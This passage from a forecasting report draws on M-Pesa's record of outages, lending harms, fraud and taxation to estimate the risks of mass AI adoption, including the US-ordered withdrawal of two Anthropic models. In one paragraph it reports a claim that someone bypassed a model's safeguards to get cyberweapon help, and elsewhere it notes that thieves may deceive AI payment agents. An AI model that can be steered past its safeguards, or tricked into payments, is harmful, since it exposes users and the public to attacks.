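The World Bank's examples from farms and clinics are promising but don't include final results. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts helped farmers make better decisions about production and investment, but the Bank gives no figures for their harvests or incomes. In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging let clinics screen nearly 40 percent more patients a day for an eye complication of diabetes. The extra screening prevents vision loss only if patients with the disease then get treatment.

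People can also benefit from AI without using it. Kenya's courts use an algorithm to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators. The World Bank says this has made assignments fairer and mediation more likely to succeed. A couple whose dispute ends sooner has gained from AI but won't be counted in any estimate of the share of people who use it. AI can also harm people whether or not they use it. In Bangladesh, a system that used phone data to find poor households for cash transfers was less accurate than traditional methods, so it could have cost some families money they needed.

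### How much work AI can improve

Mousa doubts that AI will do much for poor economies even if people there use it. AI raises productivity most in office work such as coding and analysis, and poor countries have little of that. About 57 percent of workers in low-income countries farm and a third work in services, compared with 3 percent in farming and 74 percent in services in high-income countries. Mousa disagrees with people who take comfort in this because fewer workers will lose their jobs. The same disruption produces growth, Mousa argues, so a country that avoids it will miss that growth.

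The World Bank's estimates separate jobs that AI might replace from jobs that it might improve.

| | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that generative AI could automate | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Jobs that AI could make more productive | 16.2% | 18.7% |

Developing countries have far fewer jobs that AI could automate but almost as many that it could improve, and improvement alone can produce growth. If a nurse treats more patients in a day, the clinic produces more and nobody loses a job. The 16.2 percent is an average across low- and middle-income countries, while Mousa's figures on farming are for low-income countries only, so her argument is probably stronger for Malawi than for Mexico. The estimate also describes jobs that AI could help with, and many people in those jobs may never use it.

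The World Bank's growth figures partly support Mousa. In its most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential annual growth by 2.4 percentage points in advanced economies (from 1.2 to 3.6 percent) and by 0.8 points in developing ones (from 4.1 to 4.9 percent). But the Bank attributes about two-thirds of the expected gap in productivity gains to wider adoption in advanced economies. If that is right, the mix of jobs matters less than Mousa suggests, and forecasting adoption is an important part of forecasting growth.

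### Whether information is what people lack

Mousa also argues that M-Pesa worked because it removed the obstacle people actually faced, whereas many problems in poor countries persist for reasons that advice can't fix. She cites a review of randomised evaluations of farm advice, which found that programmes often improved farmers' knowledge and sometimes changed their practices, but had inconsistent effects on yields and profits. Many farmers had no credit to buy inputs or no market for a larger crop. Similarly, finding a tumour early does little for a patient who can't get chemotherapy, and a midwife who detects a dangerous pregnancy still needs access to a surgeon, blood and electricity.

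The World Bank (2026) answers that expertise is scarce in poor countries, so AI should be especially valuable there. Mousa accepts that making a radiologist more productive matters more where there are few of them, but distinguishes better health from economic growth. That distinction is fair, so a forecaster has to say which of the two they are forecasting. A tutor like Rori might improve children's lives for years before it had any visible effect on GDP.

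Which of these arguments better fits a particular case can depend on what must happen after the AI gives its answer. The World Bank's is strongest for a pupil who comes to understand fractions, because the pupil has already gained something. A farmer who learns that the rains will be late can change what she plants, perhaps at little cost, but one who learns that her soil needs fertiliser must find the money to buy it. Mousa's argument is strongest for a patient with a suspicious scan, who still depends on a whole hospital.

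### Converting users into gains

A forecaster can write these steps as a product:

people who gain = users × share who act on the answer × share of those able to benefit

Suppose a million farmers use an AI adviser, 30 percent of them change what they do, and 40 percent of those have the credit and buyers they need to profit from the change. Then 120,000 farmers gain. Adding half a million users would raise that number to 180,000, while doubling the share with credit and buyers instead would raise it to 240,000. These figures are invented, but similar ones from a pilot would show whether adding users or improving access to credit and buyers would help more farmers.

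A rough formula for national output is:

increase in output = share of jobs AI can improve × share of those workers who use it × gain in productivity per user

If a quarter of the workers in the World Bank's 16.2 percent use AI and each produces 20 percent more, output rises by about 0.8 percent. If all of them use it, output rises by 3.2 percent. These are one-time increases in output, not additions to annual growth, and they assume that these workers produce as much as the average worker. Office workers in poor countries usually produce more than that, so the true increase could be larger.

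A forecast of benefit also needs its own test, because figures on AI use don't measure it. For example, a forecaster could ask whether a randomised trial with at least 1,000 farmers in a low-income country will report by the end of 2029 that an AI adviser raised farm profits by 5 percent or more. A probability of about 35 percent seems reasonable. Farm advice has often failed to raise profits, but one success among several trials would be enough for a yes. Forecasting the gain for a whole country would require the average result across all such trials, including those that found no gain.

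## Forecasting the risks that follow mass adoption

A trial with 1,000 farmers can show whether a service helps its users, but not what happens once a whole country depends on it. In 2009, Kenyan officials could safely let M-Pesa grow partly because it was still too small for its failure to bring down a bank. Most of its serious problems came later, as a result of its success. A forecast that AI will spread widely should therefore also cover what may go wrong afterwards and how long governments will take to respond. Mobile money provides almost twenty years of evidence on both.

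### When one company's system stops

M-Pesa stopped working properly in Kenya on 28 October 2026, starting as early as 2 am according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Safaricom confirmed a system fault but did not immediately give its cause or the number of customers affected. It was at least the third interruption of the year. The payment company pawaPay had logged an M-Pesa outage on 14 March as lasting a day (IsDown's *Performance degradation affecting Kenya M-Pesa services* (2026)) and another just after midnight on 5 May, Nairobi time, as lasting two hours (Pingoru's *Performance degradation affecting Kenya M-Pesa services* (2026)). Such logs can overstate how long an outage lasted, because a company may close an incident some time after service returns.

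These failures matter more than they once did because people now use M-Pesa for everyday spending. *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases* (Wakoba, 2026) reports that M-Pesa handled 46.4 billion transactions worth 41.7 trillion shillings in the year to March 2026. With 41.7 million active customers, that is roughly three transactions per customer per day, averaging about 900 shillings, or $7, each. The average in M-Pesa's first 18 months was 2,900 shillings, which would be even higher after adjusting for inflation. An outage in 2008 mostly delayed money being sent to villages, but an outage today can stop people from paying for a meal or a bus ride.

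An earlier M-Pesa outage lasted about two hours and affected more than 800,000 agents and merchants, according to People Daily's *M-Pesa hitch exposes risks of reliance on one provider*. Supermarkets, petrol stations and hospitals couldn't take M-Pesa payments, and neither could e-Citizen, the website where Kenyans apply for passports and driving licences. The government had recently told every ministry and county to collect its fees through that site. One passenger without cash left his national identity card with a taxi driver until he could pay. TechCentral's *M-Pesa downtime in Kenya causes chaos* (2023) reported that payments to major banks and utilities also failed when M-Pesa went down in July 2023.

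In January 2026, the central bank's governor, Kamau Thugge, told parliament that a failure of M-Pesa would "significantly impair the real economy". He said that Safaricom handled 95 percent of Kenya's retail payment transactions and that no alternative could match it. TechCabal's *If M-Pesa fails, Kenya’s financial system could wobble, central bank says* puts the value of M-Pesa's transactions in 2025 at 83.7 trillion shillings, about four times Kenya's GDP. That is twice Safaricom's own figure for a slightly later year, perhaps because one total counts both the sender's and the receiver's side of each payment. Comparing either figure with GDP exaggerates M-Pesa's importance, because the same 1,000 shillings can change hands many times in a year, while GDP counts only the value of what the economy produces.

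Competition has done little to reduce this dependence. M-Pesa had 71 percent of Kenya's mobile money market when Evans and Pirchio studied it. Its share had reached 98 percent by 2024, then fell for six quarters to 89 percent in December 2025. That is still well above Safaricom's share of phone customers, which People Daily put at close to 65 percent. A forecaster in 2010 who expected rivals to take market share from M-Pesa, as they did from Safaricom in phone calls, would have been wrong for more than a decade.

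Officials have mostly responded by trying to make the system more reliable. After Safaricom's whole network collapsed for most of a day in April 2017, Francis Wangusi, then head of the communications regulator, told The Standard that every operator had to be running 99.99 percent of the time. That allows 53 minutes of downtime a year, so a two-hour outage uses up more than two years' allowance. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Guideline on Cybersecurity for Payment Service Providers* (2019) sets requirements for responding to incidents and managing dependence on other firms, with extra ones for systemically important payment systems.

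Giving customers alternatives has been slower. Kenya's central bank is developing a system modelled on India's UPI to link banks, wallets and payment companies, which Techeconomy expected might go live by 2026. The central bank did not open consultation on a draft payments policy and bill until 21 September 2026, according to RegAlert's *Payments regulation in Kenya*.

The recent record is good enough for a simple forecast. If M-Pesa averages two outages a year that last two hours or more, and they happen independently, the chance of at least one in 2027 is 1 − exp(−2), or about 86 percent.

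### If a bank holding customers' money fails

The trust accounts behind M-Pesa held about 250 billion shillings ($1.9 billion) by the central bank's estimate, or around 6,000 shillings per active customer. The trust protects customers if Safaricom goes bankrupt, but not if one of the banks holding the money does. Such a bank failure is a realistic danger, since three Kenyan banks collapsed in 2015 and 2016.

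Suppose the trust divides the 250 billion equally among five banks and one of them fails. The trust can now reach only 200 billion, so 80 shillings back each 100 shillings of electronic money. Anyone who cashes out immediately still gets the full 100. If customers withdraw 100 billion before Safaricom stops them, 100 billion will back the remaining 150 billion of electronic money, or about 67 shillings for every 100. Each customer therefore has a reason to withdraw before the others, and the withdrawals drain the four healthy banks.

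Deposit insurance can prevent such a run, but only if it covers each customer separately. Suppose the insurer pays up to 500,000 shillings per depositor. If it treats the trust as one depositor, it pays 500,000 shillings towards a loss of 50 billion. If it treats every M-Pesa customer as a depositor, nearly all of them get their money back. It makes sense to find out which rule a country applies before estimating the risk.

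M-Pesa customers haven't suffered a loss of this kind, but safeguards also depend on companies proving that the money is there. The Central Bank of Kenya withdrew the authorisation of a small competitor, Tangaza, in October 2021. Its *Revocation of Mobile Pay Limited Authorisation as a Payments Service Provider* (2021) lists the company's persistent failure to submit audited accounts for its trust fund as one of the reasons.

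People can also lose access to their money while every bank is solvent. A fault in M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that Safaricom and the Commercial Bank of Africa built on M-Pesa in 2012, locked some customers out of their savings for about three days. Safaricom promised that nobody would lose money, but one customer told TechCabal that "people had plans for that money" (*NCBA works to restore M-Shwari after outage locked customers out of savings*). Short interruptions like this are much more frequent than bank failures, and forecasters should treat them as a separate risk.

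### Loans that arrive in seconds

M-Shwari also brought a new kind of credit. A customer applies on a phone, a program scores her using records such as her M-Pesa transactions, and the money arrives almost at once. M-Shwari charged a 7.5 percent fee on a 30-day loan, so someone who borrowed the same amount every month would pay 90 percent of that amount in fees over a year. Many competitors followed, including some apps that didn't belong to a bank. Lending by phone is now routine in other countries too. Storchi reports that almost 80 percent of the surveyed mobile money companies that offer credit make loans of up to $20.

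A lender can profit even if many borrowers default. Suppose it lends $10 each to 100 strangers and 12 don't repay. It earns $66 in fees and loses $120. It then lends $50 each to the 88 who repaid, and two default. It earns $322.50 and loses $100, so the two rounds bring in about $170 before other costs. The lender uses the small first loan to find out who repays, and the 12 people who didn't may end up on a credit bureau's list of bad debtors over $10.

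In a survey that CGAP published in 2018, more than a quarter of Kenyan adults had taken a digital loan. About half of the borrowers had repaid late at least once, and 12 percent had defaulted. CGAP's researchers also wrote that year that credit bureaus had negatively listed about 2.7 million Kenyans in three years, about 400,000 of them over debts of less than $2. A listing could keep people from getting much larger bank loans. Some app lenders also shamed defaulters by calling the contacts stored in their phones.

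Digital credit helped some borrowers. Suri, Bharadwaj and Jack (2021), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, compared people whose credit scores were just above M-Shwari's cut-off for a loan with people just below it. The groups were otherwise similar, so any differences probably came from access to the loans. About a third of those who qualified borrowed, and they didn't cut back on other borrowing. Households that qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to go without something they needed after a shock. In Nigeria, Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues (2022), in *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being*, reported a trial in which a lender approved applicants at random. Approval made people feel better off after about three months, but the researchers could rule out large effects on income or spending in either direction.

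This evidence fits the earlier findings that mobile money transfers also did more to protect families than to raise their incomes. It doesn't show that the lending boom as a whole was harmless, because M-Shwari belonged to a licensed bank, the comparison covers only people near the cut-off, and nobody has a comparable study of the apps with the worst reputations. A forecast of digital credit should allow for modest average gains and serious harm to a minority.

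In April 2020, Kenya's central bank stopped unregulated lenders from reporting borrowers to credit bureaus and ended negative listings for debts below 1,000 shillings. Parliament gave it power over digital lenders in December 2021, and the licensing rules followed in March 2022 (RegAlert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Kenya*). The rules require lenders to get a licence and disclose their charges, and forbid threats and calls to a borrower's contacts.

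Officials are still extending these rules. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2026) supports regulations for all lenders that don't take deposits. A March 2026 draft would also require lenders to prove, before approving a loan, that the borrower can repay it, according to TechCabal's *Kenya wants lenders to prove borrowers can repay before approving loans*. In the policy report *Safaricom in Kenya*, Gergogianni argues that the existing framework has brought people into the financial system without making their finances healthier. That is a harsh summary given the evidence from M-Shwari, but the new drafts suggest that officials also think the 2022 rules were inadequate.

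### Fraud against customers

A thief can steal from a mobile money customer by persuading them to hand over a PIN or approve a payment, a method known as social engineering. This is easier than breaking into the company's computers, which is rarely necessary. Another common method is the SIM swap, in which a thief gets the victim's number moved to a new SIM card and so takes over the account. In the GSMA's 2024 figures, which Storchi cites, identity fraud is the most prevalent kind at 90 percent, followed by social engineering at 88, fraud by insiders at 87, SIM swaps at 79 and cyber fraud at 60. These figures don't measure how much customers lose to each kind.

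The size of the losses is harder to establish. Storchi's worldwide totals, $500 billion for fraud and $10.5 trillion for cybercrime, cover far more than mobile money and differ too much to be useful. Safaricom reported that fraud incidents fell by 82 percent in the year to March 2026, short of its 90 percent target. It also reported recovering 46 percent of reported losses, so customers or others bore more than half. Wakoba gives no total. People who are embarrassed or don't expect their money back may never report a theft.

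Safaricom also dismissed 118 employees in connection with fraud, up from 113, and referred 14 cases to the police, up from seven. It trained 972 agents in ethics and identity checks. Kenya had 264,000 active agents in 2020, so the training reached fewer than one in 200. The company relies more on mass messages and automatic monitoring.

In August 2025 Nigeria's central bank gave the industry 60 days to fit payment terminals with location tags, to expose cloned machines. Kenya's central bank has promised guidelines on compensation, which would matter more to victims. It planned to introduce them by the end of 2026, according to *CBK sets timeline for digital fraud compensation rules* (Wanjiku, 2025). Given how long the payments law took, the chance that binding compensation rules will be in force by the end of 2027 seems to be about 40 percent.

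### A tax on transfers

Governments can also create a risk by taxing a service once it is large enough to be worth taxing. Ghana's government proposed a 1.75 percent levy on electronic transfers in its 2022 budget. After protests and a rejected budget, it cut the rate to 1.5 percent and started collecting in May 2022. The levy exempted the first 100 cedis a day, so sending 500 cedis at once incurred a levy of 6 cedis, while sending 100 cedis a day for five days incurred none. Surveys found that some people split their transfers and others used mobile money less.

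The levy raised 12 percent of its first target of nearly 7 billion cedis, according to the International Centre for Tax and Development. That was still about $129 million a year, or 1 percent of all tax revenue. The government lowered the rate to 1 percent in January 2023. Before the December 2024 election, both main parties promised to repeal the levy, and it ended on 2 April 2025.

Transactions fell sharply after the levy began, then recovered. Abounabhan notes in *Research in Brief 121* that the recovery coincided with the lower rate. Storchi, who works for the phone companies' trade association, concludes that governments shouldn't tax mobile money transactions at all. ICTD's researchers see more merit in the levy because its records helped the tax authority find people with high incomes who had never registered for income tax. But they found that low-income users bore the heaviest burden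 and inflation reduced the value of the exemption.

This history supports lowering adoption forecasts for a year or so after a new tax, but not lowering the maximum level that adoption is expected to reach. Such taxes are common enough that forecasts should allow for them. In 2025 Zambia enforced a charge on transfers, Mali introduced a 1 percent tax on withdrawals and Senegal signalled that it would introduce a tax too. Governments also back down quite often. Nigeria, for example, suspended a planned 0.5 percent levy on electronic transfers in May 2024 after public criticism.

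### How long rules take

In the table, a service counts as widespread from the first year in which available figures show at least a quarter of households or adults using it, so the true date may be earlier. A plus sign means the rule was not in place by the end of 2026.

| Risk | Widespread | Harm visible | Binding response | Years from wide use | Years from visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
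| Loss of customers' money, Kenya | 2008 | No large loss | Payment rules, 2014 | 6 | Rules came first |
| Phone-based lending, Kenya | 2017 | 2018 | Licensing, 2022 | 5 | 4 |
| Dependence on M-Pesa, Kenya | 2008 | 2017 | New payments bill still in draft | 18+ | 9+ |
| Uncompensated fraud, Kenya | 2008 | 2014 | Promised for the end of 2026 | 18+ | 12+ |
| Transfer tax, Ghana | 2020 | 2022 | Repeal, 2025 | 5 | 3 |

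Some of these dates are judgements. Fraud was clearly a known problem by 2014, when the payment regulations required companies to report it, but victims had noticed it earlier. If the 2019 cybersecurity guideline counts as the response to outages, that delay shrinks to two years. However, the guideline helps companies prepare for failures and doesn't give customers another network that everyone accepts.

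Governments dealt with two of the four visible harms within four years, so a forecaster with no other information could estimate about a 50 percent chance that a similar harm will get a binding response in that time. That estimate is weak because it rests on five cases from two countries. The cases also include only harms that became well known, and unnoticed harms may have gone without rules for even longer.

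The difference between the fast and slow cases is more useful for forecasting than the average. Kenya licensed small lenders and Ghana dropped an unpopular tax because many voters were angry and neither step required a powerful company to give anything up. In the slow cases, people have waited nine years or more. Ending dependence on M-Pesa would require Safaricom to share its market, and compensating fraud victims would require companies to pay for losses they now leave mostly to customers.

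AI could follow a different schedule. Governments can copy existing rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's launch. Kenya already had a data protection law in force when chatbots arrived. But harm from AI may take longer to notice. A mobile money customer knows within minutes that a transfer has failed, while a farmer who gets bad advice about fertiliser may blame the rain. Bad advice can therefore spread for years before anyone demands rules.

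### When a foreign government withdraws a model

Kenyans depend on Safaricom for payments, but the company is in Nairobi and answers to Kenyan regulators. Most of the AI services they use belong to companies abroad, which answer to foreign governments. On 12 June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

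*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis published three days later, identifies export control law as the most likely basis for the order. That law lets officials impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. It is legally unclear whether a person abroad who types a question into a model on an American server is receiving an "export".

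The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get help that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as narrow and says it exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government lifted the order on 1 July and Anthropic restored worldwide access the same day. The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

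The practical damage in Africa was probably slight. According to Vota's *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (2026), Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, agrees that few institutions had come to depend on either model. Abdillahi worries about the precedent because African governments had no warning and no way to appeal, and because permanent controls could leave foreigners with weaker versions of the best models. In the 1990s, export controls similarly led American companies to sell weakened encryption abroad.

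A forecaster can start from one forced withdrawal in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. At that rate, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2028 is 1 − exp(−2/4), or about 39 percent. The arrangements that followed the withdrawal could raise or lower that chance. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes them as a licensing system in practice, though the government hasn't published its framework or made clear which models it covers. Officials who examine models before release may have less reason to withdraw them later, but they have become used to deciding who gets them.

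If an AI service disappeared, adoption would usually fall much less than headlines suggest, because people can switch. Suppose 9 percent of a country's working-age people use AI, 40 percent of those users rely on the service that disappears, and three-quarters of that group move to another service within the quarter. The share of working-age people using AI then falls by a tenth, from 9 to 8.1 percent. M-Pesa's customers have fewer options, because Airtel Money is of little use to them in shops that don't accept it.

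This reasoning fails if one decision stops several suppliers at once. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American, so switching between them protects a clinic from a technical fault at one company but not from a broad US government order. Moving the servers to Africa would not fully solve this, as Abdillahi points out, because American export law can apply to the company and the technology wherever the hardware is. Chinese suppliers are outside the US government's direct control, but they bring content restrictions and dependence on the Chinese government.

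Specialised services are also slower to switch than individuals. A clinic chain that has built a tool around one model, as Penda did with GPT-4o, can't safely replace it until staff have checked that the new model raises red alerts for the right patients. If testing takes two months, a 19-day withdrawal could interrupt the service for all 19 days. The forecaster should ask whether the service has already tested a second model, preferably from another country, on real cases.

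### Open models as a fallback

That second model could be open-weight, meaning that anyone may download its weights (the numbers that make it work) and run a copy. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A hospital that already has a copy can therefore keep using it whatever the developer or the developer's government later decides.

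The quality of open models is now a minor obstacle for most services in this report's range, from lesson plans to crop advice. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The best open models are still far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which teachers in Sierra Leone found useful.

Running the model is harder. The World Bank estimates that 10 billion parameters require 2 to 20 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model would need 200 to 2,000 gigabytes, far more than a phone or a clinic's laptop has. Someone has to own or rent suitable servers, and most of the chips in them are American designs subject to export controls. A small open model can run on a laptop, but it handles difficult questions and less common languages less well. A country that rents foreign servers for its fallback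 may only shift its dependence to the companies that own them.

Policy could also change. The American framework doesn't cover open models, but Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the approach to Chinese ones as unsettled. A ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting these models and discourage developers from publishing the next version, though it couldn't erase copies that people already have.

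The June order has increased interest in such fallbacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that the order led to proposals in India for an annual fund of 500 billion rupees and calls to embrace open-source and Chinese models. Few African governments could afford a similar fund. Abdillahi thinks building AI capacity across the continent could take five to ten years and urges governments to negotiate over access as a bloc in the meantime. Building that capacity resembles the slow cases in the table because it is expensive and depends on people outside the government's control.

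Open models are therefore a good fallback only if an organisation has set one up before its supplier disappears. A forecaster can give a service better odds of surviving a supplier's withdrawal if its staff have already run it on an open model for at least a week.

### Where AI and mobile money meet

AI and mobile money are now intertwined, so some risks of AI will reach people through their phone wallets even if they never use a chatbot. The most obvious is fraud, which can grow even if AI is less persuasive than a human swindler, because a program can call many more people. Suppose a swindler phones 50 people a day and cheats 1 percent of them out of $20 each, making an average of $10. A program that calls 5,000 people a day in a convincing voice and fools only 0.2 percent of them would make $200, and it could do so in languages the swindler doesn't speak.

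Safaricom's record suggests that this shift had not yet become dominant in the year to March 2026, when in-person schemes contributed most to social engineering. Cheap automatic calls don't replace someone standing next to the victim. A sensible early warning would be Safaricom reporting that calls or messages have overtaken in-person schemes. I think there is about an even chance of that by the report for the year to March 2029, though a change in how the company classifies fraud could produce the same result.

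Mobile money companies also use AI to detect fraud. Storchi reports that M-Pesa uses it to flag payments that are unusual for a customer, and that Airtel Money in Rwanda trains its software on past frauds. Because there are so many legitimate payments, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. M-Pesa handles about 127 million transactions a day. Suppose one in 100,000 is fraudulent, and the software catches 90 percent of those but also flags one legitimate payment in 10,000. Every day it would flag about 1,140 frauds and 12,700 legitimate payments, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. Blocking every flagged payment would inconvenience thousands of customers, but if the company only sends warnings, people may learn to ignore them.

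Payments that software makes on a customer's behalf would give thieves another target. *Safaricom's New M-PESA Scan-to-Pay, Tap-to-Pay and AI Pay* (Bwire, 2026) describes new ways to pay, including one called AI Pay. If an AI system can start a payment, a thief may try to deceive the system instead of its owner, and compensation rules will have to specify who bears the loss.

AI could also change mobile lending through credit scoring. Better software should predict more accurately who will repay, which could spare people loans they can't afford and help lenders meet Kenya's proposed test of ability to repay. It could also persuade lenders to lend to many more people. If a lender has a million borrowers and 12 percent default, 120,000 people default. If better scoring cuts the rate to 8 percent and the lender expands to two million borrowers, the number rises to 160,000. A regulator who tracks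 only the default rate would see an improvement, even though 40,000 more people had defaulted.

A forecast about AI lending should therefore specify the number of people in default as well as the default rate. When the first loan apps appeared, Kenya's central bank had to wait for a new law. Under the licensing rules of 2022 it already has authority over the lenders, so it doesn't need another law each time they change their software.

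### Risks that don't carry over

A run on deposits has no counterpart in AI use. A chatbot holds none of its users' money, so a rumour that its owner is in trouble gives them no reason to rush. If the company fails, they lose a service and perhaps their saved conversations or a prepaid subscription, but one customer's withdrawal doesn't reduce what is left for the others. The trust accounts, audits and insurance that protect M-Pesa balances are therefore of little use as models for regulating chatbots, except where an AI service also holds or moves money.

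A tax like Ghana's wouldn't apply directly to a free chatbot either, because there is no payment to take a percentage of. Governments can still tax what people need to reach it. In 2018 Uganda began charging 200 Ugandan shillings a day, about 5 US cents, for using social media, including WhatsApp. Three years later it replaced the charge with a tax on internet data. A similar charge today would apply to people who use AI through WhatsApp, and a daily fee is highest per message for those who send only a few. A teacher who asks three questions a month, each on a different day, would pay far more for the fee than for the data.
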